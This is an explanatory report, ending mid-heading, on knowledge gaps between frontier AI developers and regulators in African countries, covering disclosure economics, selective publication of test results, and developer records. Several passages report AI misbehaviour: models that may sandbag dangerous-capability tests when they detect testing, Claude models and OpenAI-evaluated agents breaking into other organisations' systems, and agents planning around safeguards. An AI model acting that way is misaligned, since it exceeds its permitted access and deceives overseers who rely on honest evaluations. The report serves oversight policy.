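# Knowledge asymmetries between frontier AI developers and regulators in African countries

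## Frontier AI companies and the African authorities that oversee them

A knowledge asymmetry exists when a company knows more about its product than the authority that oversees it. Some asymmetry is normal. A drug maker knows its drug better than the medicines agency does, and a bank knows its loan book better than the central bank does. Licensing, inspection and compulsory reporting exist largely for this reason. The most capable AI models are harder to oversee, particularly in Africa. A handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build them, and a user in Lagos or Nairobi can often use a new model on the day it is released, before any African authority has examined it.

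### What the companies build

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can draft letters, translate, write computer code and answer medical questions without having been built for any one of these tasks. The company that trains the model is its developer. Examples include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses the model in a product or service, such as a Kenyan bank that runs its customer chat on an OpenAI model. Unlike the bank, the developer may have no licence, address or regulator in Kenya.

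Developers train a model in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing and code, and after each batch the developer adjusts the model's parameters (the many billions of numbers, also called weights, that determine its output) to improve its predictions. This takes thousands of specialised chips and usually weeks or months. The resulting model encodes a great deal of knowledge but is a poor assistant. In post-training, the developer trains it further on worked examples, people's ratings of its answers and tasks that a computer can mark, until it follows instructions, uses tools and declines certain requests.

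Testing runs alongside both stages and intensifies before release. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. It might measure whether the model can break into a computer network, whether it misreports its own work, or whether a persistent user can talk it out of a refusal. Each evaluation consists of a set of tasks, a way of running the model on them and a rule for scoring the answers, and the score depends on all three. A model that fails a task on one attempt may pass if the tester allows ten attempts or gives it a web browser.

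Passing an evaluation also doesn't settle how a product will behave in use. *It Arrived As Infrastructure*, a newsletter essay by enamara on African AI governance, cites a VentureBeat Research survey of 573 technical leaders. Half of the enterprises had released an AI feature that passed internal evaluations and then failed when customers used it, and a quarter of those had this happen more than once. These businesses were testing their own products for their own customers, which should be easier than evaluating another company's product.

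When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a document that describes the model's tests and safeguards. The developer writes the card and decides most of its contents. The company continues to make changes after release. It can retrain the model, alter the filters that screen requests, or replace the model altogether, sometimes under the same product name.

### How a model reaches an African user

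Frontier AI reaches users in Africa most visibly through apps. Anyone with a phone and an account can ask ChatGPT or one of its rivals a question. The model runs in a data centre that is probably on another continent, so only the question and the answer travel. Africa has an estimated 0.6 per cent of the world's data centre capacity, according to industry figures reported by Capital FM, a Kenyan broadcaster.

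Businesses more often pay for access through an application programming interface (API). The business's software sends text to the developer's servers and gets text back, and the business pays by volume. Customers see the name of the business, such as a lender or a clinic, but may never learn whose model produced the reply or that the business has switched models.

A third route is office software. According to enamara, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reached most African universities, ministries and large enterprises inside Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant in a package they already paid for, and no procurement committee considered it. The essay gives no figures, so "most" is an impression, but when a supplier swaps the model inside an existing subscription, there is no new purchase to review. Some of these institutions will have to regulate the technology.

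Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model. A university in Dakar can keep a copy on its own machines, retrain it on Wolof and remove its safeguards, and the developer may never know. African governments release open-weight models too. The OECD, the rich countries' policy organisation, built its case study *AI governance in Africa* around a March 2026 workshop with officials from 12 African countries. The case study describes Karnak, Egypt's national Arabic model, as an open-weight platform that already processes government documents.

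### Why there is no import checkpoint

The procedures that control the import and sale of medicines and phones do not work for frontier models. Whoever imports a medicine signs for the shipment and normally needs an authorisation before selling it. Phones and radio equipment commonly go through type approval, in which a communications regulator certifies a design before shops can stock it. A frontier model used through an app or an API never enters the country, so it has no importer. A model built into office software arrives as an upgrade to a licence the customer already holds. Open weights do cross the border, but as an encrypted download that a network operator cannot easily tell from any other large file.

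Customs control would leave gaps even for physical goods. Dealers in Rwanda already sell imported cars with autonomous-driving hardware, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda's Skills-First Path to Ai Governance*, although nobody has certified the self-driving functions for local use. If a driver switched one on and crashed, Rwandan law does not make clear who would be liable.

A government can require by law that AI providers register their systems with the authorities before deploying them. China does this for certain systems, according to *Nigeria's AI Governance Approach*, a survey by Buza and Taha (2026) for the monitoring project Digital Policy Alert. But a foreign company will comply only if the market is worth the delay. The attorney Sidney (2026) raises this concern in *Africa Is Writing AI Rules Faster Than the World Notices*, which describes the continent's main risk as "governance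 without power". Sidney argues that a rule binds a vendor when the state can audit and punish it and has something it needs, such as market access, a large procurement budget or control of infrastructure. The OECD says governments have limited options for influencing AI developed and operated abroad, and names taxes on revenue earned locally and conditions on market access.

Nigeria probably has the closest things to a checkpoint for AI systems. Since February 2025, federal institutions have needed clearance from the National Information Technology Development Agency before buying an AI-enabled system worth 10 million naira or more. The communications regulator's Internet Code of Practice would require internet providers to notify the regulator before deploying AI that affects network management or dealings with customers. This requirement was due to start in August 2026, but in July the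 communications ministry ordered regulators to keep existing arrangements unchanged while it prepared a national policy, and Buza and Taha could not say whether the requirement would still start in August. The central bank requires independent yearly validation of the AI models in banks' anti-money-laundering systems.

All three rules apply to the deployer. The agency, internet provider or bank must answer for a model it did not build, and can tell the regulator only what the developer has told it or what it has learned from testing. The procurement rule is also triggered by a purchase, so it might not apply when a new model is added to an existing subscription.

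### Who regulates

The most widespread regulators are data protection authorities, which enforce laws on how organisations collect and use personal information. Around 45 African countries had such a law by May 2026 and 39 had a working authority, up from fewer than ten in 2015, according to iAfrica's (2026) summary of a report by the Nairobi policy organisation The Lawyers Hub and the French development agency. WeeTracker's *Africa Data Watchdogs Hand Down Fines, Prison Terms As Enforcement Ramps Up* (2026) reports that the cryptocurrency company Yellow Card found the same two figures. CIPIT's *Data Governance Across Africa*, a dashboard from a law and technology centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, lists 44 laws and 37 authorities for April. It also lists seven countries with no general law, which leaves three of the 54 African countries unaccounted for. Tech Economy's *Paradigm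 Initiative Calls Out African Countries Yet to Enact Data Protection Laws* lists recent additions to the total in Djibouti in June 2025, the Gambia in September 2025 and Burundi in January 2026.

These authorities have grounds to regulate AI because AI products use personal data and many data protection laws restrict fully automated decisions. Several governments are now building on this legal basis. Angola, for instance, is adding rules on credit scoring and algorithmic transparency to its 2011 data protection law. TechCabal's *Why African countries are using data protection laws as backdoor* (2026) reports that analysts at the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, see this as the defining approach of the continent's current round of digital reform.

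The authorities do use their powers. Nigeria's authority fined the pay-television company MultiChoice 766 million naira (about $500,000) in July 2025 for unlawful data transfers and intrusive processing. Kenya's authority fined a school about $35,000 in 2023 for publishing pupils' pictures without their parents' consent. In Uganda, a court sent a director of a digital lender to prison. None of these cases depended on how anyone had trained or tested an AI model, so a regulator could win them all without having read a system card. Mercy King'Ori, who leads the Forum's Africa work, told TechCabal that the regulators' capacity is the weak point and that most are still young institutions.

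Other regulators share responsibility for oversight. In Nigeria, the communications commission oversees internet providers, the competition and consumer protection commission covers digital platforms, and the central bank supervises financial firms. The OECD found that most African countries have some version of this arrangement, but that these regulators have limited technical capacity to assess AI-specific risks and that coordination between them is at an early stage.

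Governments are also setting up bodies specifically for AI. The table shows their status as of July 2026 in the nine countries that Buza and Taha compared.

| Country | Body | Role and status |
|---|---|---|
| Algeria | Scientific Council for AI | Advisory; exists |
| Egypt | National Council for AI, Quantum Computing and Emerging Technologies | Oversees the national strategy; exists |
| Ethiopia | Ethiopian AI Institute | Research and policy design; exists |
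| Ghana | Responsible AI Authority | Announced; not yet operating independently |
| Kenya | Office of the AI Commissioner | Proposed in the AI Bill |
| Morocco | National Agency for AI Governance | Proposed in a bill |
| Nigeria | National Centre for AI and Robotics | Research and capacity building; exists |
| Nigeria | National AI Commission | Proposed in a bill |
| Rwanda | National AI Agency | Approved by Cabinet |
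| South Africa | AI Regulatory Authority | Proposed in a policy since withdrawn |

The bodies already at work advise, coordinate or do research, while most of those meant to regulate have not yet been set up. Rwanda's new agency might become an exception, but allAfrica interprets its mandate as leaning towards promotion, with unclear authority to compel anyone. The pattern extends beyond these nine. Biometric Update's *Africa's AI ambitions depend on stronger digital public infrastructure, expert says* reports that a review of Cameroon's plans in September 2026 found neither its proposed AI authority nor its presidential council in place.

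### Strategies, declarations and the missing statute

Two continental documents set out African governments' stated plans for AI, but neither gives regulators any power over foreign developers. The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which ministers adopted in Accra in July 2024, lists fifteen areas of action and calls on member states to write national strategies and develop rules for the safety and security of advanced AI. The Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, signed in Kigali on 4 April 2025, promises a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, an Africa AI Council and shared policy tools.

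Fifty-two states endorsed the Declaration, though some accounts say 54. The text reproduced in AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has 54 signatories, but two of them are the African Union and Smart Africa, an intergovernmental digital alliance. Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of the Congo are not among the signatories. CIL (2025), the newsletter of a centre for international law in Singapore, gives the same breakdown.

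Sources disagree on how many African countries have a national AI strategy. For April 2026, Yellow Card counted 16, the OECD's table lists 17, and the African AI Governance Index, cited by Biometric Update, had 22 published and 21 more in drafting. The counts differ partly because it is unclear when a strategy exists. The OECD says Algeria adopted its strategy in 2024, while Buza and Taha describe the same document as still being drafted. The OECD dates Ghana's to 2023, but the cabinet approved it only in February 2026, according to Ugwumba's *Why 'Development' Is the Wrong Regulatory Concept for African AI Governance*. Capital FM counted six strategies in July 2024 but left out Tunisia's, which the OECD dates to 2022, so some of the apparent growth since then reflects differences in counting.

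Gabon was still finalising its draft national AI strategy at the end of November 2026 (Whitehead, 2026, *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030*). South Africa's government published a draft AI policy on 10 April and withdrew it on 26 April (Whitehead, 2026, *South Africa's AI policy reset is a chance to build the rules*). At least a tenth of the draft's academic references were fictitious, according to a law firm's analysis in iAfrica's *South Africa to Draft National AI Action Plan in 90 Days*. In November, President Cyril Ramaphosa promised an action plan within 90 days and wrote that advanced AI needs independent evaluation.

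The companies sometimes help draft national AI strategies. Ugwumba found that Nigeria's strategy describes itself as "guided" by a Google report that recommends cloud-first policies, and that it was developed at a workshop co-created with Meta, Google and Microsoft. Its map of the country's AI sector lists Google and Microsoft as "Platform Enablers" and has no category for companies that the state regulates. Ugwumba calls this regulatory capture. The term seems a little strong, since the strategy isn't binding and also draws on UNESCO's ethics recommendation and an American risk framework. Still, a ministry that turns to the companies for help with its strategy may later find it hard to know which of their claims to question.

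No African country appears to have had a comprehensive AI statute in force at the start of December 2026. The best evidence is Buza and Taha's finding that none of the nine countries they covered had one as of July. Kenya's bill was before the Senate and Morocco's was before its House of Representatives. Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u write in allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026) that Ethiopia had also tabled a draft. The evidence for the other 45 countries is thinner. TechCabal in March and the OECD in the spring described governments relying on data protection, consumer and sector law, and neither named an AI statute in force in Africa.

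## Four kinds of knowledge gap

The phrase "knowledge asymmetry" covers at least four situations, and a measure that fixes one may do nothing for the others. For example, an AI statute could give a regulator in Nairobi the right to demand a developer's test results, but it would not provide staff who can interpret them, and on some questions the developer does not know the answer either.

| Gap | Who knows | What would narrow it |
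|---|---|---|
| Private information | The developer knows; the regulator does not | A duty to disclose, or access to the developer's records |
| Expertise | The facts are available, but the regulator cannot interpret them | Trained staff, or help from someone who has them |
| Shared ignorance | Nobody knows | Research, and caution in the meantime |
| Local knowledge | People in the country know; the developer does not | A way to get what they know into the developer's tests |

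### One case of each

Some of the information a regulator needs exists only in the developer's files. For example, a developer might test whether its new model will help to write phishing messages, which trick people into giving up their passwords. If the first results are poor, the engineers might adjust the test, run it several more times and publish only the best score. A regulator in Accra would not see the other scores or know how many runs there were, and hiring better analysts would not reveal them. The regulator would need the files, or a rule that makes the developer report every run and penalises it for leaving any out.

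Outsiders can't easily tell how often this happens, but the conditions for it exist. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up, described them in its *Preliminary Report* of July 2026. Developers have information about their own systems that nobody else has, and they largely design the methods for evaluating those systems. The law requires some disclosures, but government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. The Panel wrote that "assurance of safety largely depends on developer goodwill" without the kind of rigorous independent assessment that drugs and aircraft go through.

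Eight of the Panel's members come from African countries, and its report represents the members' broad consensus. The report summarises expert opinion and adds no new evidence on this point. The passage cites only the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose first author, Yoshua Bengio, also co-chairs the Panel.

Open-weight models show what an expertise gap looks like when most of the secrecy is gone. A regulator in Malawi can download the parameters tonight and run any test it likes without asking the developer. As the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes, this openness lets outsiders audit a model, but local communities need a great deal of capacity-building before they can assess one safely. Billions of numbers mean nothing to an office with nobody to write an evaluation and no machine large enough to run the model. A right to demand the weights would be worthless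 here, since the regulator already has them. It needs engineers and computing power, or a university or foreign institute whose judgement it trusts. (The case isn't quite pure. A developer can publish the weights and keep its training data and test results to itself.)

Shared ignorance could arise if a model can tell when it is being tested. The Panel warns that such a model could deliberately underperform on an assessment of dangerous abilities and so look safer than it is. The developer's score would then be wrong, and the developer might not know. A regulator with access to all the developer's files would find the same wrong score.

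This ignorance extends to the future. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) leaves open whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand them and plan around them. According to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* (2026), Bengio separates what scientists know about AI risks from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", where experts still disagree. Disclosure by developers cannot settle those disagreements, but a regulator can follow the research, watch how systems behave in use, and keep them out of places where a mistake would do serious harm.

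Developers can also lack knowledge. The Panel gives the hypothetical but realistic example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa that works through mobile money and a local language. A fraud investigator or mobile-money kiosk operator in Kampala may know how such a scam opens, what sum sounds plausible and which official the caller pretends to be. A test writer in San Francisco probably doesn't, and will write tests about e-mail and bank transfers instead. Forcing the developer to disclose everything it knows would not supply this knowledge. Somebody has to collect what the investigator knows and turn it into test cases, and the developer has to be willing to run them.

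The gaps make one another worse. A regulator without expertise won't know which private information to ask for, and a developer without local knowledge won't have run the tests the regulator would most like to see.

### Hidden quality

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) is the classic economics paper on private information, and its main example is used cars. An owner learns over time whether a car is good or a "lemon", American slang for a bad one. Buyers can't tell, so good cars and lemons sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, who keep them. The average quality on sale then falls, buyers offer less, and more owners withdraw their cars.

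Akerlof shows that the market can disappear. Suppose the quality of cars, *x*, ranges evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at *x* and a buyer values it at 1.5*x*, so every car ought to change hands. But at a price *p*, owners offer only the cars they value at less than *p*. For any price up to 2, the average quality on offer is *p*/2, which a buyer values at 1.5 × *p*/2, or only 0.75*p*. Above 2, every car is on offer, but the average one is worth only 1.5 to a buyer, so nobody buys at any price.

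The market for frontier AI has not disappeared. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to the UN Panel. One reason is that users can judge much of the quality for themselves, such as whether a letter reads well, although safety is harder for them to judge. Another is that the harm often falls on someone other than the user, such as the victim of a scam written with a model, whereas the buyer of a lemon bears the loss.

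A more modest point about incentives does carry over. Akerlof argues that when buyers judge a product by the average of its kind, the reward for good quality goes mostly to sellers as a group and little of it to the seller who provided that quality. A developer that spends a month testing its model against East African fraud will get little credit in Kampala if nobody there can tell that model from one whose developer skipped the testing.

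Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names and licensing as ways markets cope when buyers can't judge quality. A brand name helps because disappointed customers can stop buying from the company. This gives Ugandans some protection, since a developer sells much the same model everywhere and has a reputation to protect in larger markets. That protection doesn't extend to faults that only Ugandans would notice, and if they stopped buying, the company's revenue would barely change.

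Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) report in *AI Governance through Markets* that AI service providers have also offered guarantees to keep up their sales, in the form of unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover a customer's losses. An indemnity protects whoever signed the contract, which may be a bank but is unlikely to be the bank's customers. Tomei and colleagues also propose insurance, audits, procurement standards and investors' checks, all of which put a price on AI risk. They concede that insurers struggle to assess such opaque systems.

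### Why silence should be bad news

In Akerlof's model, sellers cannot prove that a used car is good. In 1981, two economists analysed the case where a seller can prove it but doesn't have to disclose the evidence.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a box that could hold anywhere from 0 to 100 apples. Only the seller knows the number. The seller cannot lie, but can say nothing or something vague. If the label reads "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, they should conclude that the box is empty. A seller who expects buyers to reason like this does best by stating the true number. Grossman proves the result even for a monopolist whose customers have never bought the product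 before, which is roughly the position of a developer releasing a new frontier model.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reaches the same conclusion using a "persuasion game" between a seller and a buyer. The seller holds *N* pieces of data and can reveal or conceal each one, but cannot misreport any. In equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour, the buyer assumes that anything missing is unfavourable, so the seller hides nothing that matters. Milgrom gives a regulated firm facing a regulator as one example of such a game.

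If this worked for frontier AI, African regulators would hardly need disclosure laws. They could assume the worst about every unmentioned danger and wait for developers to prove them wrong. Grossman does conclude that when disclosure is free there is no case for making it compulsory, but urges "extreme caution", since the theorem fails when disclosure is costly. It depends on quite a list of premises:

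- The seller cannot lie, because others can check its statements cheaply.
- The buyer knows what the seller could have disclosed.
- The buyer knows that the seller has the information.
- Disclosure costs the seller nothing.
- The buyer can understand all of it.
- Silence costs the seller something.

The premise that developers report honestly probably holds up best for a small regulator, while most of the others fail. A developer that published false test results would risk its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit in its home country, so scrutiny by others gives a regulator in the Gambia some protection.

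Grossman's buyer can see the size of the box, but a regulator that has never seen a full list of a developer's tests doesn't know whether it is looking at six results out of six or six out of 600. Milgrom says explicitly that for the theorem to hold, the buyer must in effect be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Grossman describes the opposite case in a footnote on house buyers. A house can have so many defects that a buyer has no idea what to ask, and a law that makes the seller reveal any known defect can then help. A regulator new to frontier AI is in much the same position as that buyer. But under such a law, sellers who fear lawsuits disclose an enormous amount, some of it irrelevant, and the buyer then has to find the part that matters.

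A developer's silence is also hard to interpret. If a developer publishes nothing about fraud in Mandinka, a language of the Gambia, the results may have been bad, or nobody may have run the test. Even a developer with a sound model can have good reason not to publish. As Tomei and colleagues point out, disclosure can expose a company's proprietary technology, and detailed results may also show attackers where a safeguard is weak. A regulator that always treats silence as evidence of a problem will therefore sometimes be wrong.

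Even when a developer discloses information, a regulator may not be able to understand all of it. Milgrom considers a buyer who can absorb only *k* of a seller's *N* pieces of data, and finds an equilibrium in which the seller always reports the *k* most favourable. The buyer correctly assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst item reported, but still doesn't learn what it was. A regulator with two people to read technical documents can likewise absorb only a small part of the information, and the developer can choose what goes in the summary.

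In both papers, the penalty is automatic because a suspicious buyer pays less or buys less. A regulator isn't buying anything, so it has to impose the penalty another way, such as by issuing a fine or refusing permission. Nigeria could do this through its clearance rule for federal purchases. If a Gambian regulator merely announced that it assumed the worst about a model, people in Banjul would go on using the app.

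The theory also requires buyers to be suspicious of missing information, and many people aren't suspicious enough. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had volunteers play a simple version of the disclosure game. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was missing unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. A government office differs from an experiment with volunteers, but a small regulator lacks this kind of feedback because it may look at only a handful of models a year and seldom find out which of them were faulty.

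Grossman offers a partial solution. When quality is too difficult to describe or check, the seller can guarantee the outcome. A car buyer with a full warranty against breakdown doesn't need to understand engines. Similarly, a central bank that can't read an evaluation could require a lender's AI supplier to pay for every wrongful account closure. But this only works if somebody notices the failure and a court can make the supplier pay. Slightly bad medical advice is much harder to notice than a closed account.

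### What one reported pass is worth

Selective disclosure can do a lot of damage without a single false statement. Suppose that 10 per cent of new models have a certain serious flaw. A test catches 80 per cent of the flawed models and wrongly fails 10 per cent of the sound ones. (These figures are invented for the example.)

Out of 1,000 models, 100 have the flaw and 900 do not. The test passes 20 of the flawed models and 810 of the sound ones, so 20 of the 830 models that pass are flawed:

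P(flaw | one pass) = (0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.02 / 0.83 ≈ 2.4%

One pass on one test cuts the risk by about three-quarters, which is well worth having.

Now the developer runs five versions of the test, with different wording and settings, and publishes a pass if it gets at least one. If the versions make their errors independently, a flawed model fails all five with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, so it has a 67 per cent chance of passing at least one. A sound model is almost certain to pass at least one.

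P(flaw | at least one pass in five) = (0.1 × 0.672) / (0.1 × 0.672 + 0.9 × 0.99999) ≈ 7.0%

The published sentence, "the model passed our safety test", is the same in both cases and true in both cases. The more versions the developer runs, the less it means:

| Versions run, with only a pass reported | Chance that the model is flawed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 3.9% |
| 3 | 5.1% |
| 5 | 7.0% |
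| 10 | 9.0% |
| 20 | 9.9% |

After twenty versions the regulator knows almost nothing that it didn't know before the testing began.

Versions written by the same team will tend to share blind spots. If all five always agreed, picking the best would leave the risk at 2.4 per cent. Real tests probably fall somewhere between full independence and full agreement.

How well the regulator can judge the risk depends on which gap it has. If it believes that the developer ran one test, it will put the risk at 2.4 per cent when the right figure is 7 per cent, an error due purely to private information. If it knows there were five versions but can absorb only one result, like Milgrom's overloaded buyer, it will correctly say 7 per cent but can't improve on that estimate. A regulator that can read all five results learns far more, because the chance of a flaw is about 99 per cent if only one of them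 was a pass and about 0.2 per cent if four were.

That well-informed regulator can also draw conclusions from results the developer withholds. If it knew there were five versions and saw only one pass, it would treat the four missing results as failures and assume a 99 per cent chance of a flaw, so a developer with better results would hurry to publish them. The disclosure argument works again, but only because the regulator knows how many versions there were. Milgrom mentions but does not explore the case in which the buyer cannot verify that number, which is the normal case for frontier AI.

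This suggests a demand that developers could meet fairly easily. A developer could register the number and type of its planned tests before running them, without revealing the questions, much as drug companies register clinical trials. A regulator could then notice that four of the five results were missing without having to understand every test.

### What is general and what is specific

Much of this problem is not peculiar to Africa, since regulators everywhere depend on what the companies choose to tell them. The UN Panel's statement about private information concerns government experts in general, and shared ignorance is by definition the same in Washington as in Lusaka. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models. It would be a mistake to treat all this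 as an African failing, or to assume that copying a richer country's institutions would solve it.

Countries do differ in their ability to penalize developers that withhold information, and population explains only part of the difference. Malta has fewer people than almost any African country, but it belongs to the European Union, which can set conditions for access to a market that no developer wants to lose. The Gambia mostly has to request information from developers on its own.

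Expertise is also easier to acquire in some places than in others. A German ministry with no evaluators can look for them in nearby universities and companies. Malawi has far fewer people to recruit and much less money to pay them. Computing power is also concentrated elsewhere. According to figures the Panel cites, the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, and China had 15 per cent. All other countries, including Germany and Malawi, share the remaining 10 per cent unequally. The Panel also cites a UN trade agency's count of 118 countries, most of them in the global South, that take no part in the main discussions of AI governance, so their officials miss meetings where they might learn what to ask.

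The difference may be greatest in local knowledge. A regulator in California worries about scams that the developer's staff also receive on their phones. The Panel found that evidence on the effects of AI comes mainly from high-income, English-language settings, and that safeguards against misuse may not fit how people elsewhere use the technology. The less a country resembles those settings, the less a developer is likely to know about how its product could go wrong there.

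African regulators also differ in how much they can learn about a model. An Egyptian regulator could in principle ask Egyptian colleagues for the test records of Karnak, the national Arabic model. For ChatGPT, it has about as little access as a regulator in Malawi. But both regulators have some access to fraud reports, complaints and people who know how local scams work, which developers lack. A developer that wants its safeguards to work in Kampala needs this information, and a regulator could reasonably ask for test results in return.

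## What developers know about training and testing, and what they must disclose

A regulator can't ask for a record unless it knows the record exists. Developers keep at least nine kinds of information that could change a decision in Accra or Nairobi. They publish some of it and send some to authorities in Europe or California, but much of it never leaves the company. A lot of what outsiders know about this information concerns Anthropic, because it has let outside reviewers read its internal risk reports. Its problems are therefore better documented than its rivals', but not necessarily worse.

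### What is in the files

A developer knows roughly which websites and books went into pre-training, how much text was in each language, and what its engineers filtered out. If an education ministry in Dakar learned that a model had seen very little Wolof, it would probably test the model in its own classrooms before buying it. A data protection authority would care more about whose personal information was in the data, and might open an investigation.

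The developer also knows how much computing power the training took. European and Californian law both use this figure to decide which models need extra scrutiny, so a regulator who knew it could tell whether a foreign authority may already have a file on the model. But training compute is a poor guide to the pace of progress. Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the Californian nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which tests AI models, was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this acceleration.

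Post-training depends on people who write and rate answers. The developer knows who hired them, which languages they speak and what instructions they followed. Some of this work took place in Nairobi. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had sent descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to the outsourcing company Sama, whose Kenyan staff labelled them for a safety filter and took home less than $2 an hour. A Kenyan labour inspector who knew about such a contract could visit the contractor, which has premises in Kenya even if the developer does not. An AI regulator would instead want to know whether any Swahili speakers had rated the model's answers in Swahili. If none had, the regulator would be unwise to approve a Swahili product based on English results.

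To judge how much a published pass is worth, a regulator needs the full evaluation record, including failed runs, the number of attempts and the format of each test. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports Anthropic's warning that a safety score can change with the order of the answer options or with a switch from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. A regulator that saw a model pass in one format and fail in another would ask for more tests before clearing a purchase.

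Developers also know how hard their testers tried to draw out what a model can do, for instance by giving it better tools, more attempts or some extra training. This work is called elicitation. If testers made little effort, a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks an ability. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi cites a test from that model's system card of whether the model could time harmful actions strategically. Anthropic had under-elicited the model so badly that it doubted the result, and it had no other test to use instead. The company deserves some credit for admitting this. A central bank deciding whether lenders may let an AI agent move money should treat such a score as missing.

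Testers may also have examined a different version from the one on sale. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, notes that before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it gave METR an early version that was better at AI research than the final one. This difference made the test stricter, but a tested version could just as easily be weaker than the released one, so a regulator would want to know exactly which version was tested before relying on a result.

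Safeguards sometimes fail without any user noticing. Anthropic runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on 133 million contractor chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed the lapse in August, in the fourth section of a long report, and most press coverage led with something else. A health-security agency that knew about the lapse would ask which traffic a filter covers and how often somebody checks that it is on, instead of accepting the filter's existence as sufficient.

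Incidents are harder to disclose because the developer may not know about them. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. The company found the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a batch of transcripts, which staff came across in August while assembling transcripts for METR. That batch contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

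If a national cybersecurity team had heard about the January case at the time, it could have looked for similar traffic on its own networks. No disclosure law could have produced that warning, because Anthropic did not know about the case then either. The company found the fourth case only because it was preparing files for an outside reviewer, which suggests that outside review can be useful even when the reviewer finds nothing new.

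Developers also know about new models before the public does. Anthropic finished training three models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October 2026, The Indian Express reports. Model 3's training ended in August or September, and thezvi identifies Mythos 5.2 as a variant of it, so the company knew roughly what was coming about two months before the public did. Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed their own risk thresholds. A central bank with two months' notice of a more capable model could issue a fraud warning earlier, or postpone approving a system designed to withstand weaker attackers.

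A developer can use accounts, payments and network addresses to estimate how many people use its model in each country, in which languages and for what purposes. If Ghana's health regulator learned that many Ghanaians were asking a chatbot about drug doses, it would test the chatbot's dosing advice first. Without such figures, the regulator has to guess how to assign its few technical staff.

### Four levels of access

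How much of this an outsider can learn depends on the access it has.

| Access | Questions it can answer | Questions it can't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | What the developer reports having tested, and which rules it has set itself | What the developer left out |
| Black-box access | How the current version responds to a given input | Why it responds that way, what data went into it, how it did on earlier tests |
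| Weights and internals | What the model can do without its safeguards, and to some extent what happens inside it during a test | How many tests the developer ran, and what has gone wrong in use |
| Staff and records | Failed runs, incidents, lapsed safeguards, unreleased models, use by country | Harms that nobody has looked for |

With black-box access, a tester in Kigali can find out whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in Kinyarwanda, which the developer may never have checked. But if the chatbot refuses to answer, the tester can't easily tell whether the refusal came from the model or a separate filter. The developer could also change either one the next day.

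A tester with access to the weights can run the model without the filter. The tester can also train the model further, which is the most thorough form of elicitation. But the weights contain no record of how many safety evaluations the developer ran or how many the model failed.

Answering that kind of question requires access to a developer's staff and records, which few outsiders have had. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts of the report. It again shared an unredacted report for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which includes a synopsis of what the public version leaves out. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and internal tools much like those of its own risk assessors. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator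 METR employee-level access to its models*, they can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of material such as customer data and some details of model architecture.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) says that a government body receiving information from developers should be able to keep secrets, understand the material, act on it and stay independent. Its examples are American and British bodies, such as the two countries' AI safety institutes. Two of its authors worked at Google DeepMind, so the list is probably a fair guide to what a developer would ask of an African regulator before giving it this level of access. A young data protection authority with no AI engineers would not yet be able to understand the material and might struggle to show that it can keep secrets. The paper also says that governments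 will need time and talent to build these qualities, and it allows for different agencies to receive different kinds of information. A national cybersecurity agency might therefore qualify before a general AI regulator does.

### What companies publish by choice

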